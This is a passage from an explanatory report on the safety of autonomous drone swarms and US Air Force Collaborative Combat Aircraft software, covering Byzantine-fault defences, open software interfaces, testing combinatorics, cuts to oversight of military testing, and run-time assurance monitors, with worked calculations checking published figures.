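Brief interruptions do less harm than permanent ones. In a simulation with 14 nodes, LeBlanc and colleagues made the best-connected node faulty and removed about half the links at random in nine steps out of every ten. The healthy nodes still agreed, but more slowly. In theory, agreement is guaranteed as long as the network keeps returning to a sufficiently robust state within a limited time. Intermittent jamming may therefore only delay agreement, but steady jamming or a drone that has flown too far away can remove the guarantee.

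It is also hard to check whether a network is good enough. LeBlanc and colleagues had no efficient method that works for networks in general, and the direct approach is to test every pair of non-overlapping groups of drones. Five drones have 90 such pairs and 20 drones have about 1.7 billion, and the links change as the drones move. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) describes the stronger network condition as a trade-off for a method that is easy to compute. Other methods need fewer links but usually require every node to have a map of the whole network, which *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) calls unrealistic for large networks.

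A swarm could also operate without messages between vehicles, as light-show drones do. According to *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms*, such a swarm is immune to jamming of those messages but coordinates less efficiently.

### Experiments with Byzantine robots

Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, tested a different defence on up to 24 small wheeled robots. The robots drove at random over a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on the share of white ones, which was 25%. Up to nine of them always reported 0%. If every report had counted equally, nine would have pulled the average down to about 16%.

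The robots kept a shared record on a blockchain, a ledger that each of them stored and that no single robot could alter. Each robot had to spend tokens to submit an estimate. A program on the blockchain rewarded robots whose estimates were close to the group's current average and rejected the other estimates, so robots that kept sending bad estimates ran out of tokens and could no longer take part. With nine Byzantine robots, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. The robots took longer to agree as the number of Byzantine robots rose, because fewer usable estimates came in.

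Five physical runs for each setting gave good evidence that small robots could run such a system. But the number of robots was fixed from the start, and the false reports were crude. *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) tested more careful misbehaviour in robots training a shared machine-learning model. Some robots first made good contributions to earn tokens, which they could later use to manipulate the model. When there were three or more of these robots, they consistently earned more tokens than the healthy ones.

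Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues found further weaknesses in the 2023 method when robots could join during a run (*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, 2026). If half the original robots were Byzantine, they pulled the average towards zero, and the filter then rejected accurate estimates from healthy newcomers as outliers. Robots whose false reports stayed just inside the filter's tolerance could also gradually lower the average.

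In the replacement system, each robot lists the robots it suspects, and the blockchain program removes any that appear on at least half the lists. Newcomers must supply valid estimates before they can join these votes. Zakir and colleagues simulated an initially healthy swarm of 12 that Byzantine robots kept joining, with two more entering whenever the swarm removed a robot. When newcomers needed ten valid estimates to vote, the Byzantine share rose to as much as 80% but fell below a third after the influx stopped. When newcomers needed only one, Byzantine robots took over and voted out healthy ones.

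The researchers then used eight physical robots to test both waiting periods against crude and subtle false reports. The number of robots fell much as it had in simulation, but they ran each of the four combinations only once with physical robots. The system also removed some healthy robots. The white tiles lay in clusters, so a working robot could report an unusual figure because of where it had been. A drone that is first to detect something real could look faulty for the same reason.

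The time between assessments is another obstacle to using this method on larger vehicles. In the simulations, the robots normally assessed one another about every eight minutes, and a boat at 30 knots covers more than seven kilometres in that time. These systems seem better suited to deciding which vehicles may stay in a group during a long mission than to stopping a bad message before a vehicle acts on it.

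False positions may need a faster response, because drones that locate themselves partly by measuring their distance from one another can pass on their errors. *Fault-Tolerant Cooperative Positioning for UAV Swarms in Degraded Environments* describes a test with four drones, two of which had corrupted motion-sensor readings for 15 seconds and received no corrections from fixed radio beacons. If uncorrected, the acceleration error would put a position estimate more than 200 metres out after those 15 seconds. The test was meant to show whether the other two drones could still locate themselves accurately. W-MSR would offer no guarantee with half the group faulty, even if every drone could communicate directly with every other.

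Comparing different kinds of evidence can help where counting members cannot. In the simulation by Borghoff and colleagues, the software confirmed a threat only if radar, radio detection and a camera agreed within a few seconds. The software never released a mission in 60 runs in which the researchers supplied evidence that conflicted or arrived too late, or withheld the human authorisation. They also found that the software gave a confirmed threat a new time stamp, so camera evidence up to about two seconds old could support a threat that then counted as valid for a full ten seconds. Other parts of the system would have treated the evidence as newer than it was, even though no robot had sent a false message.

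## One company's mission software on another company's combat aircraft

The US Air Force is buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters and take tasks from their pilots. It eventually wants about 1,000 of them. It is buying the aircraft and their mission software from different companies, whereas in the swarm experiments the people who wrote the software also chose the robots it ran on. The Air Force wants each company's software to work on every aircraft. This gives it a choice of suppliers but creates far more combinations than anyone can test in flight.

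### Where the standard divides the software

The programme depends on the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned interface standard. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft maker supplies the vehicle control software ("flight autonomy"), which performs the primary flight functions, and a second company writes the mission software ("mission autonomy"), which handles tactics. Both must comply with A-GRA, and the aircraft maker integrates the mission software into its aircraft. A consortium has also produced a development kit for companies that write mission software, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*.

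At a panel in February 2026, Timothy Helfrich, the officer in charge of buying the Air Force's fighters, described the boundary between flight autonomy and mission autonomy (transcript in Air & Space Forces Association, *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force*, 2026). He said the flight autonomy handles anything closely tied to flight safety, and the mission autonomy does what a pilot would otherwise contribute. He wants to be able to change or replace the mission autonomy quickly.

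The Air Force chose this boundary partly to avoid reapproving the whole aircraft after each update. When it made A-GRA public, it promised in *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* that mission software could be changed rapidly "without impacting airworthiness". An airworthy aircraft is fit to fly, but it can still follow a bad order into the path of another aircraft. The boundary keeps the evidence about the lower layer valid when the mission software changes, but someone still has to show that the new software's orders are safe.

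### What has flown so far

The Air Force announced the first integrations on 12 February 2026. Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software had flown General Atomics' YFQ-42A prototype for more than four hours while a person on the ground sent it commands, Air Force Times reported. Shield AI's Hivemind was installed on Anduril's YFQ-44A prototype but had not yet flown it. Hivemind first flew the aircraft on 24 February, and the aircraft then switched to Anduril's own Lattice software without landing. Anduril said both programs had carried out the same test points, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*.

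These flights showed that one company's program can control another company's jet through the standard interface, and that a second program can take over in flight. They covered three of the six possible pairings of those three programs with the two prototypes. The magazine reported that Sidekick and Hivemind had each flown both companies' aircraft, but Ben Bradley of Shield AI told the magazine that Hivemind had flown the General Atomics prototype only in simulation. Hivemind had flown the MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone.

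The manoeuvres were basic. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit working out how to use the aircraft, compared the software to a student pilot, who must first show that they can stay in their airspace and avoid other aircraft. Helfrich said both programs had behaved as they did in simulation, although the teams were still learning how to account for wind and wind shear.

In June 2026 the Air Force ordered production of both aircraft, now called the FQ-42 and FQ-44, four months ahead of schedule. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives a target of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. Six companies won places on a six-year software contract: Anduril, Collins, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also received money for the first of two six-month competitive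 phases, and the Air Force plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in November two or more of the aircraft flew in formation for the first time, controlled by Hivemind, and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range.

The Navy also uses A-GRA interfaces. On 11 December 2025, off California, Hivemind flew two BQM-177A target drones directed by a virtual F/A-18 fighter. The drones defended assigned patrol areas against two simulated enemy aircraft. The Navy and its contractors took 16 months to reach this flight, according to Southern Maryland News Net.

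#### The crash in April

A YFQ-42A crashed after take-off from a company airport in California in April 2026, but nobody was hurt. General Atomics stopped all its test flights and opened an investigation, according to Defense One's *General Atomics pauses drone wingman flight tests after crash* (2026). The company's president later traced the fault to a new high-performance autopilot that General Atomics had developed for this prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

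The failure was therefore in the vehicle control software, which is supposed to stay fixed while the software layer above it changes. A month earlier, Air & Space Forces Magazine had reported that software companies could update their programs without worrying about the aircraft's safety, because its flight software was "already settled". On a new aircraft both layers are still changing, and a test of one is valid only for the version of the other installed at the time.

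### What the Air Force gains from open interfaces

The case for separating the layers is strong. If one company controls both, the Air Force must pay that company's price for every change and wait for its engineers to make it. Under the June contract, the Air Force can buy licences from any of the six suppliers at any point in the six years. A company that loses one round can return with a better product, as Anduril appears to have done. Anduril was never confirmed as one of the five companies on the original software contracts, and it seems to have developed its program with its own money.

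Software changes should also be faster. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* promises that software can be moved between aircraft in hours, although installing a program is only part of making it safe to use. Bradley says that Shield AI can integrate Hivemind with a new aircraft in weeks. Replacing an operator's interface once took four months, but with the A-GRA standards it has taken less than five hours in the laboratory, according to Military Embedded Systems.

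Replaceable software also helps with safety. If a serious defect turns up in one mission program, the Air Force could stop using it and keep the aircraft flying on another, provided someone has already tested the replacement on the same aircraft. With a single built-in product, it would have to ground the whole fleet.

The drone maker Skydio takes the opposite approach and designs the aircraft, its onboard software and its cloud services together. A company spokesperson told Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Autonomy Stack* that this lets it optimise perception, planning and control as one system. Skydio has a commercial interest in this argument, but its approach does help with testing, because its engineers can inspect the code on both sides of every internal interface. Under A-GRA, the people who wrote the mission software may never see the autopilot's code.

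### Why a matching interface is not enough

An interface standard lets a tester check that one program sends messages the other can accept. Whether the two behave safely together also depends on what each program's developers assumed about the other program. Engineers sometimes write these assumptions as a contract, of which message formats are the easiest part to standardise. For example, a contract might state that the vehicle control software will begin a turn within a fifth of a second, provided that its orders stay within certain limits. The combination is safe only if each program's guarantees cover everything the other relies on.

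Timing is harder to get right than message format. If two jets approach head-on, each at 250 metres per second, the distance between them shrinks by 250 metres in half a second. A program that works well with position reports a twentieth of a second old may turn too late on an aircraft whose reports are half a second old, even if every message is correctly formatted. The delay may also vary with how busy the computer is, so a program can pass a short test on the ground and still react too late in a crowded sky.

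Mistakes over units are simpler, but one led to the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. One program reported thruster impulse in pound-force seconds and another treated the figures as newton-seconds. A good standard should prevent that error by fixing the unit for each field. A subtler error can remain even when both programs use metres, because "height" may mean height measured by air pressure or by satellite. At cruising altitude, the two figures can differ by hundreds of metres and both still be plausible.

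Manoeuvre limits differ from one aircraft to the next. In a level turn, the radius is

r = v² / (g√(n² − 1))

where v is the speed, g is 9.81 metres per second squared and n is the load factor, or lift divided by weight. At 250 metres per second, an aircraft that can turn at a load factor of 6 needs a radius of about 1,080 metres. One limited to 4 needs about 1,650 metres. (These limits are for illustration and are not those of the real aircraft.) Suppose a company tunes its collision avoidance on the first aircraft and then installs it on the second. The program orders the tight turn, the vehicle control software reduces it to what the airframe can bear, and the aircraft swings 570 metres wider than planned. Each layer has done its job, and the escape route may now run through another aircraft.

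Two layers of software can also conflict when they react to the same hazard, as when a boat's mission software and its collision avoidance turn it in opposite directions. In a formation of jets, the conflict might repeat. If an aircraft drifted too close to its neighbour, its collision avoidance could move it away. The mission software would then detect that it was out of position and steer it back, triggering the avoidance again. The Air Force has hired Merlin Labs to work on how A-GRA handles emergencies, including fault detection and recovery, according to Flying.

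The problem is more awkward because the aircraft makers, who are responsible for integration, also compete in software. Anduril has to make Shield AI's program work on the FQ-44 while offering its own software, Lattice, for the same aircraft. Even if Anduril is fair, its own programmers can ask a colleague how the autopilot behaves near its limits, while Shield AI's programmers have to rely on Anduril's documentation.

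### How quickly the combinations grow

Suppose an air force has four mission software products, keeps three current versions of each, and flies them on five types of aircraft. That makes 12 software builds and 60 pairings of build and aircraft type.

That is for aircraft flying alone. If any pairing can fly with any other, the number of different formations of k aircraft is C(n + k − 1, k), where n is the number of pairings and C counts choices, as in the k-out-of-n model. For 60 pairings, this gives 1,830 formations of two aircraft and 595,665 formations of four, not counting variations in weather or enemy action.

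| Products | Versions of each | Aircraft types | Pairings | Formations of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 595,665 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 8,855 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 3,060 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 70 |

The table suggests that giving up old versions would sacrifice the least. Keeping all four products but approving only one version of each removes more than 98% of the four-aircraft formations without reducing competition. However, every squadron would have to update at the same time, which may be difficult in a war. The Air Force's A-GRA page lists simultaneous updates across the whole fleet as an advantage, but they also raise the risk of a common-cause failure.

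Choosing a single supplier reduces the count further but increases that risk. The Air Force's plan for a primary supplier would move it partway in this direction. It now has two aircraft types and three funded programs, which make six pairings for each set of current versions, or 126 possible formations of four. The problem is still manageable at that size but will be much less so if later CCA models and all six suppliers come into use.

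Testers do not need to try every combination of conditions, because most faults do not require many conditions to occur together. With the 12 builds, five aircraft types, ten kinds of weather and ten enemy tactics, there are 6,000 combinations for a single aircraft, but 120 well-chosen tests can include every possible pair of settings at least once. Those tests would reveal a build that always fails on one aircraft type, or always fails in icing. They could miss a build that fails only on that aircraft type in icing, and faults at the boundary between two companies' software may well depend on three conditions in this way.

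### What each kind of test can miss

Most testing of mission software takes place in simulation, where a crash destroys no aircraft and a computer can run thousands of missions overnight. Simulation also provides some coverage of the missing pairings, since the Air Force requires Shield AI to fly both prototypes there. But a simulator contains only what its builders put into it, so if they model the wind as steady, the software is never tested in gusts. Developers also tune their programs on simulators, so a program can perform well there because it has been fitted to the simulator's errors. Helfrich said that pilots who had watched the software perform a task hundreds of times in simulation asked to see less information about its actions. Their request is reasonable if the simulation is accurate, but showing them less is dangerous if the simulation has errors that the extra information would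 have revealed.

Surrogate aircraft expose the software to real wind, radios and delays without risking a scarce prototype. The Navy has used its BQM-177A target drones this way, and Ceder reported that an MQ-20 Avenger stood in for a future combat aircraft in the September 2026 mission-planning test. The Air Force has shown that an F-22 pilot can direct a surrogate with the equipment the service intends to field. A surrogate cannot test how the mission software works with the intended aircraft, because its airframe and vehicle control software are different. Flights on an MQ-20, for example, would not have revealed a fault in an autopilot designed for the YFQ-42A.

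Live-virtual tests mix real aircraft with simulated ones. In the Navy's test in December 2025, the two target drones were real, but their leader and their enemies were simulated. This lets testers stage an air battle cheaply and try manoeuvres that would be reckless with a person in the other aircraft. But a simulated fighter leaves no turbulence, and its position is known exactly, whereas a radar has to find a real one. The simulated enemy also behaves only in ways that someone anticipated.

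Large exercises fill some of these gaps. According to *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026), the Air Force planned to bring the aircraft to Emerald Flag, their first exercise at that scale with crewed aircraft. Jensen has said that when a drone joins a strike package of 150 aircraft, everyone else has to trust it to stay in its assigned block of airspace, including on the way home. Exercises are good at revealing mismatches between what people expect and what the software does, but each one offers only a few flights, under safety rules that keep aircraft further apart than they might be in combat.

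#### After every update

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change to check that the change has not broken anything. It matters more for CCA than for most aircraft because the Air Force intends to update the software constantly. Jensen wants crews to land, tell the supplier what they disliked, and fly a corrected version the next morning, although he admitted that this may be some way off.

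Simulation could just about keep to that schedule. A suite of 10,000 half-hour scenarios run at real-time speed takes 5,000 hours of computing, which 500 computers can finish in ten hours. An update for five aircraft types needs five times as many computers to finish in the same time. If all 10,000 runs are clean, the rule of thumb used for the light shows puts the failure rate below about 1 in 3,300 with 95% confidence, but only for conditions like those simulated. The count of clean runs restarts with each update. Flight tests cannot be repeated nearly this fast, so overnight updates would in practice rest on simulation alone.

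In ordinary software, an engineer can often show that a change affects only one part of the program and rerun only the tests for that part. This is much harder when the program contains a neural network, because retraining it on one new situation can alter its response to others. Old tests also don't cover new behaviour. Fasano and Silva would recheck every update against their fixed list of prohibited behaviour, with each item traced to a known hazard. A run-time monitor that enforced the list in flight could reduce the amount of testing needed.

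Changes to the lower layer also matter. In the example with 60 pairings, a new build of one mission program affects five pairings, while a new autopilot for one aircraft type affects 12. Any repair to the YFQ-42A's autopilot after the April crash would have cast some doubt on earlier results for Sidekick on that aircraft.

Testers also need to know why the software did what it did. A crew can ask a human wingman, but Jensen said that debriefs of mission software had involved engineers searching through code, which takes too long for a squadron. He wants to question a large language model about the flight instead. But such a model can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the actual decision, so its answers would have to be tied to recorded data from the aircraft.

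### The office that is supposed to check

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after a run of embarrassing weapons failures, to judge independently whether new weapons work. DOT&E lists uncrewed systems among the areas where the Pentagon lacks test capability. It argues that because safety, secrecy and cost limit live tests, the simulations that supplement them need rigorous validation. It has also warned that the complexity of software and AI models "cannot be adequately tested in dedicated operational tests alone", and proposes planning tests from the start of a programme and using data from all stages of development.

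That approach needs testers in more programmes, and earlier, but the office now has far fewer of them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within a week. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), justified the cuts by citing an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential functions. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who led the office during the first Trump administration, doubted that 30 people could do the work the law requires.

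*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. As of February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects on the Pentagon's fast-track route for prototypes and early fielding. Staff told GAO that the armed services could use that route to avoid operational tests the law requires. The Breaking Defense article *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". In August, a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) to the Pentagon cited the same findings and said the office's budget had been cut by almost 80%.

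GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and GAO has long recommended open interfaces and repeated cycles of design and testing. CCA looks good by that standard, since both prototypes flew within 18 months of the contract. But GAO disputes the common complaint that testing causes delays, because in its experience tests mostly reveal problems that optimistic plans had overlooked. The 2026 report does not assess CCA individually, so the public has no independent account of how its software is performing.

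The aircraft makers lead much of the early testing, together with an Air Force test unit at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Jensen's unit works beside them, but he described its later role as learning and trying out ideas "rather than worrying about validation and verification of system requirements". That work is useful and gives pilots an early say in the design, but someone must still have the job of finding out whether the system meets its requirements.

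Under the June contract, the Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if a program provides what its operators need, judged by their feedback and by performance in combat. Operators will soon notice software that flies clumsy intercepts or ignores their instructions, but a fault that appears once in 10,000 flights would probably not affect the fee until it caused an accident.

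## A search-and-rescue swarm designed for certification

Fasano and Silva proposed a fixed component to enforce limits on military mission software that keeps changing, but they did not design the component. In August 2026, a team at Mälardalen University in Sweden published a detailed design for civil search-and-rescue drones in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*. The team treats the swarm's coordination software as untrusted and puts a separate hardware monitor between it and the flight controls. They have not built or flown the system, but they give enough numbers for readers to check their argument.

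### A backup that takes over in time

In run-time assurance, a monitor watches a complex controller, or a person, and overrides it when safety requires. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces the idea with a rescue from May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while an instructor in another aircraft radioed him to recover. During the third call, an automatic system calculated that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled it up.

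The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which a Carnegie Mellon University report described in 1996. A complex controller runs the vehicle most of the time. A simpler, verified controller can keep the vehicle safe but may do little else. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the vehicle reaches a state from which that controller could not keep it safe. Engineers can replace the complex controller without re-verifying the monitor or the simple controller.

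The difficulty is knowing when to switch to the backup. Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs v²/2a, or 10 metres, to stop. If it is only 8 metres away, braking can no longer prevent a collision. Hobbs and colleagues therefore count a state as safe only if the vehicle can stay within its limits from then on. The backup also has to suit the vehicle. A multirotor can stop and hover, while a fixed-wing aircraft needs a safe circle to fly.

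The standards body ASTM presents this approach in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) as an alternative way to meet safety requirements when developers can't certify a complex function by traditional methods. The standard lists faster updates after certification among the benefits. Hobbs and colleagues warn that developers still need some confidence in the main controller. If the monitors kept sending drones home, a search swarm might be safe but would fail to find missing people.

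### Different levels of trust inside one drone

In civil aviation, the more harm a software failure could do, the more rigorously the software must be developed. Traditional design assurance levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions with no effect on safety. A higher level requires more evidence that developers have found and corrected their mistakes. The level describes the development process, so a level B label doesn't measure how often the software fails.

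The Mälardalen team assigns level C to the flight software, which runs on two flight computers. Swarm coordination, target detection and collision avoidance are at level D and run on a single mission computer. The monitor, at level B, has its own hardware and its own connection to the flight computers, so a flood of messages on the main network cannot block its commands. The extra equipment makes the design suitable only for drones heavier than about 10 kilograms.

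The team sets these targets:

| Hazard | Severity | Target rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Collision involving several drones | Catastrophic | below 10⁻⁹ |
| Unauthorised control of the swarm | Catastrophic | below 10⁻⁹ |
| Uncontrolled crash of one drone | Hazardous | below 10⁻⁷ |
| Loss of the command link | Major | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Failure to detect the search target | Minor | below 10⁻³ |

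A rate of 10⁻⁷ means one crash in ten million flight hours. By the rule of thumb used for the light shows, testers would need 30 million hours without a crash to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. Twenty drones flying day and night would take about 171 years to log those hours, so the case for safety has to rest mainly on the design.

The crash target is also much stricter than the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires. The team assumes a search over a sparsely populated area, which falls under the fourth of six European risk levels. At that level, EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510* (2024) allows technical faults to cause a loss of control about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hundred times the team's rate. Even for the two highest risk levels, EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510* (2025) limits hazardous failures to 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ per flight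 hour, with development at level C.

The 2024 guidance also supports using a monitor. EASA does not require assurance work on the software in one part of a drone if another, sufficiently independent part can contain the effects of its errors. But the guidance doesn't cover AI and assumes that each control station operates one aircraft. A developer would have an easier numerical target but no settled way to apply it to a swarm.

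### A motor fault, from sensor to swarm

The team describes what should happen when a short circuit in one motor of a six-rotor drone cuts that motor's thrust by 40%. Within 50 milliseconds, the monitor identifies the fault by matching an unexpected turn with a spike in electrical current. By 100 milliseconds, it has ordered the flight computer to control the drone with four motors instead of six and limited the drone's speed.

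The speed limit comes from a safety contract, which assumes that the monitor has power and the sensors work. While both are true, the monitor must mark propulsion as "degraded" and limit the drone's speed if a motor's speed differs too much from the commanded speed or the battery voltage falls too low. A second contract makes the drone land when its satellite position becomes too uncertain. A third sends it back to base when its link to the swarm fails.

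By 200 milliseconds, the drone has broadcast a health report that lists navigation and communications as nominal and propulsion as degraded. The e-pucks with dead motors held back their swarm because their signals showed only that they were present. The drone's health report separates its ability to communicate from its ability to fly, so the others can keep using it as a radio relay without relying on it to search.

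The drones divide up work by comparing costs, which depend mainly on distance. A degraded drone has an infinite cost for tasks that need agile flying, but a finite one for hovering as a relay. Its neighbours should have taken over its search area by 500 milliseconds.

That last step looks optimistic. Giacomossi, who also led the August design, simulated a similar auction with Haglund and other colleagues in *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions* (2026). They simulated eight drones and ran 100 trials for each setting. When one drone failed, its tasks took an average of 13.1 seconds to pass to another drone, and when two failed, the average was 17.7 seconds. A central program settled the auctions in these trials, and the team expects real radio delays to make reassignment slower.

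A 13-second delay does little harm to a five-minute search. It matters more if other drones are flying close behind the damaged one, because their collision avoidance has to keep them apart until the new plan arrives.

#### The first tenth of a second

The 100-millisecond limit comes from a calculation of how fast a drone tips over. A thrust imbalance ΔF at the end of an arm of length l produces an angular acceleration of

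α = ΔF × l / I

where I is the drone's moment of inertia, its resistance to being turned. With the paper's values of 60 newtons, 0.5 metres and 0.25 kg·m², α is 120 radians per second squared. The team takes 30 degrees, or 0.524 radians, as the largest recoverable tilt, so the time available is

t = √(2 × 0.524 / 120) = 0.093 seconds

The paper gives a range of 80 to 150 milliseconds as support for its 100-millisecond limit, but its own example gives 93 milliseconds. A monitor that took the full 100 milliseconds would act 7 milliseconds late, when the drone had already tilted by 34 degrees.

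The error is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. A hovering 10-kilogram drone needs about 16 newtons from each of six motors, so a 40% loss in one removes less than 7 newtons. At that imbalance, the drone would take about 280 milliseconds to tilt by 30 degrees, even if the flight computer made no correction. The 30-degree figure may also be conservative, since Borghoff and colleagues note that the PX4 autopilot tilts a multirotor by up to 45 degrees in ordinary acceleration.

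The formula is also too generous because it ignores the speed of rotation. In the 60-newton case, the drone is turning at about 640 degrees per second when it reaches 30 degrees, and it will keep tilting after the monitor acts. Even if the remaining motors could push back as hard as the fault pushed, they would have to start at 15 degrees, after 66 milliseconds, to stop the tilt at 30. As with the drone approaching the wall, a tilt within the limit may already be unrecoverable. The team leaves the final figure to hardware tests.

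### Why the monitor must catch 99.91% of faults

The team's reliability model starts from a flight computer that develops a dangerous fault once in 10,000 hours. The monitor catches a share C of these faults, and the drone then continues safely or returns to base. A missed fault leads to a crash. The monitor's own hardware can also fail undetected, which the team assumes will happen once in 100 million hours. The crash rate is then approximately

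λ = 10⁻⁴ × (1 − C) + 10⁻⁸

For λ to stay below 10⁻⁷, the first term must be less than 9 × 10⁻⁸. Dividing by 10⁻⁴ gives 1 − C < 0.0009, so C must exceed 0.9991, which means the monitor must miss fewer than nine faults in 10,000.

Nobody has measured whether a real monitor meets this requirement. To show that one does, by the same rule of thumb, testers would have to inject more than 3,300 representative faults without the monitor missing any. If the target were EASA's 10⁻⁵, the required coverage would fall to about 90%, and 30 or so faults would be enough.

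The model also counts faults in the flight computer but not in the motors, although a motor fault is the paper's main example. If each of the six motors had a dangerous fault once in 100,000 hours, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total fault rate would rise to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour and the monitor would need to catch 99.94% of faults.

The team also leaves out second failures. It assumes that a damaged drone gets home within ten minutes and puts the chance of another failure in that time at 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. That is 170 times the 10⁻⁷ target, although the paper describes it as below the hazard threshold. Leaving out second failures is still reasonable, because they matter only after a first one, and multiplying by the first fault's rate of 10⁻⁴ gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. But the ten-minute assumption fits the main example badly, since that drone stays in the air as a relay.

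The assumption that failures are independent is a more serious problem. The team calculates that two navigation channels, each failing at a rate of 10⁻⁴, will fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁸. In the beta-factor model, if only 1% of failures affected both channels, the rate would be about 10⁻⁶, ten times the target. Both channels run the same navigation software and depend on satellite signals, so a single fault could plausibly affect both. EASA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the developer can show that they are independent, and tells developers to look for shared software, power supplies and satellite navigation.

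The team acknowledges that a shared power supply or clock could undermine the separation between the monitor and the mission computer. The monitor also gets some of its evidence from the equipment it checks, so a fault that corrupted this evidence would be harder to catch. In one of the paper's examples, the monitor learns of a motor error through a report from the flight control system that detected it.

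The researchers describe their three contracts as necessary but not sufficient for safety, and they have not yet formally verified the monitor's logic. The model is most useful for identifying what would have to be proved about a real monitor.

### When every drone does the safe thing

The argument is weakest on collisions between drones. The team reasons that a corrupted flight path from the swarm software can cause a collision only if the monitor misses it. The team then checks the risk against 10⁻⁷, the target for a single crash, although its target for a collision of several drones is 10⁻⁹. If the monitor misses 0.09% of corrupted paths, the level D software would have to produce such a path less than once in 900,000 hours to meet the stricter target.

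It is also unclear how the monitor would detect a bad path. The three contracts cover motors, batteries, satellite reception and radio links, but not the distance between drones. Two drones that are working properly could follow crossing paths without breaching any contract.

In the paper's fault tree, a collision requires both the swarm's planning and the drone's own collision avoidance to fail. Both run on the same mission computer, so a drone would lose both if that computer crashed. Its neighbours might still avoid it, unless the same software defect had stopped their computers too.

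Identical monitors can create a similar common-cause failure. If jamming degraded satellite reception across the search area, every monitor could order its drone to land at once, perhaps in a lake. The design also allows for a ground relay that extends the swarm's radio network. If the relay failed and the drones lost their links, they would all return to base. Either response makes sense for one drone, as idling did for one Navy boat in May 2025.

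The team plans for many drones returning at once by assigning each its own altitude in advance. This is a good choice because it works without communication between drones, and a loss of communication may have triggered the return. But a drone may have to pass through other drones' altitudes to reach its own, and it must leave its altitude to land. If 20 drones share one landing pad and each needs it for 30 seconds, the last waits nine and a half minutes. Some may not have enough battery left to wait, and one with a weak motor may be unable to hold its altitude. The return therefore needs a landing order and spare battery capacity as well as separate altitudes.

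Safety rules can also stall a swarm. In the simulation by Giacomossi and colleagues, each drone moved away from neighbours that came too close. When one drone detected a possible target, the three nearest had to take up positions around it and vote on whether it was real. Sometimes the avoidance rule trapped a drone before it reached its position, and the mission stalled because the vote had no time limit. The searches succeeded in 97% of trials with one failed drone and 93% with two, and the researchers attribute the unsuccessful searches to this kind of deadlock.

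Existing rules and research offer limited help with the safety of the group as a whole. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) recommends that operators examine common failures when many drones fly in relation to one another, as in a light show. EASA leaves the risk of two drones colliding to a future revision and expects operators to have their own way of keeping drones apart. Research on run-time assurance has concentrated on the safety of the individual vehicle, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026). Checking the mission's rules requires another monitor that uses information about the whole group.

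### A last safeguard without software

The Mälardalen monitor runs on separate hardware but is still a digital device with programmed logic. Borghoff and colleagues want protection that works even if an attacker takes over all of a drone's software. Their Guarded Swarms design adds an analog circuit board between the flight controller and the motors. Its circuits compare signals such as tilt, distance to an obstacle and power with fixed limits, and any one circuit can block or restrict a command. The circuits have no program for an attacker to alter, and they can react in microseconds.

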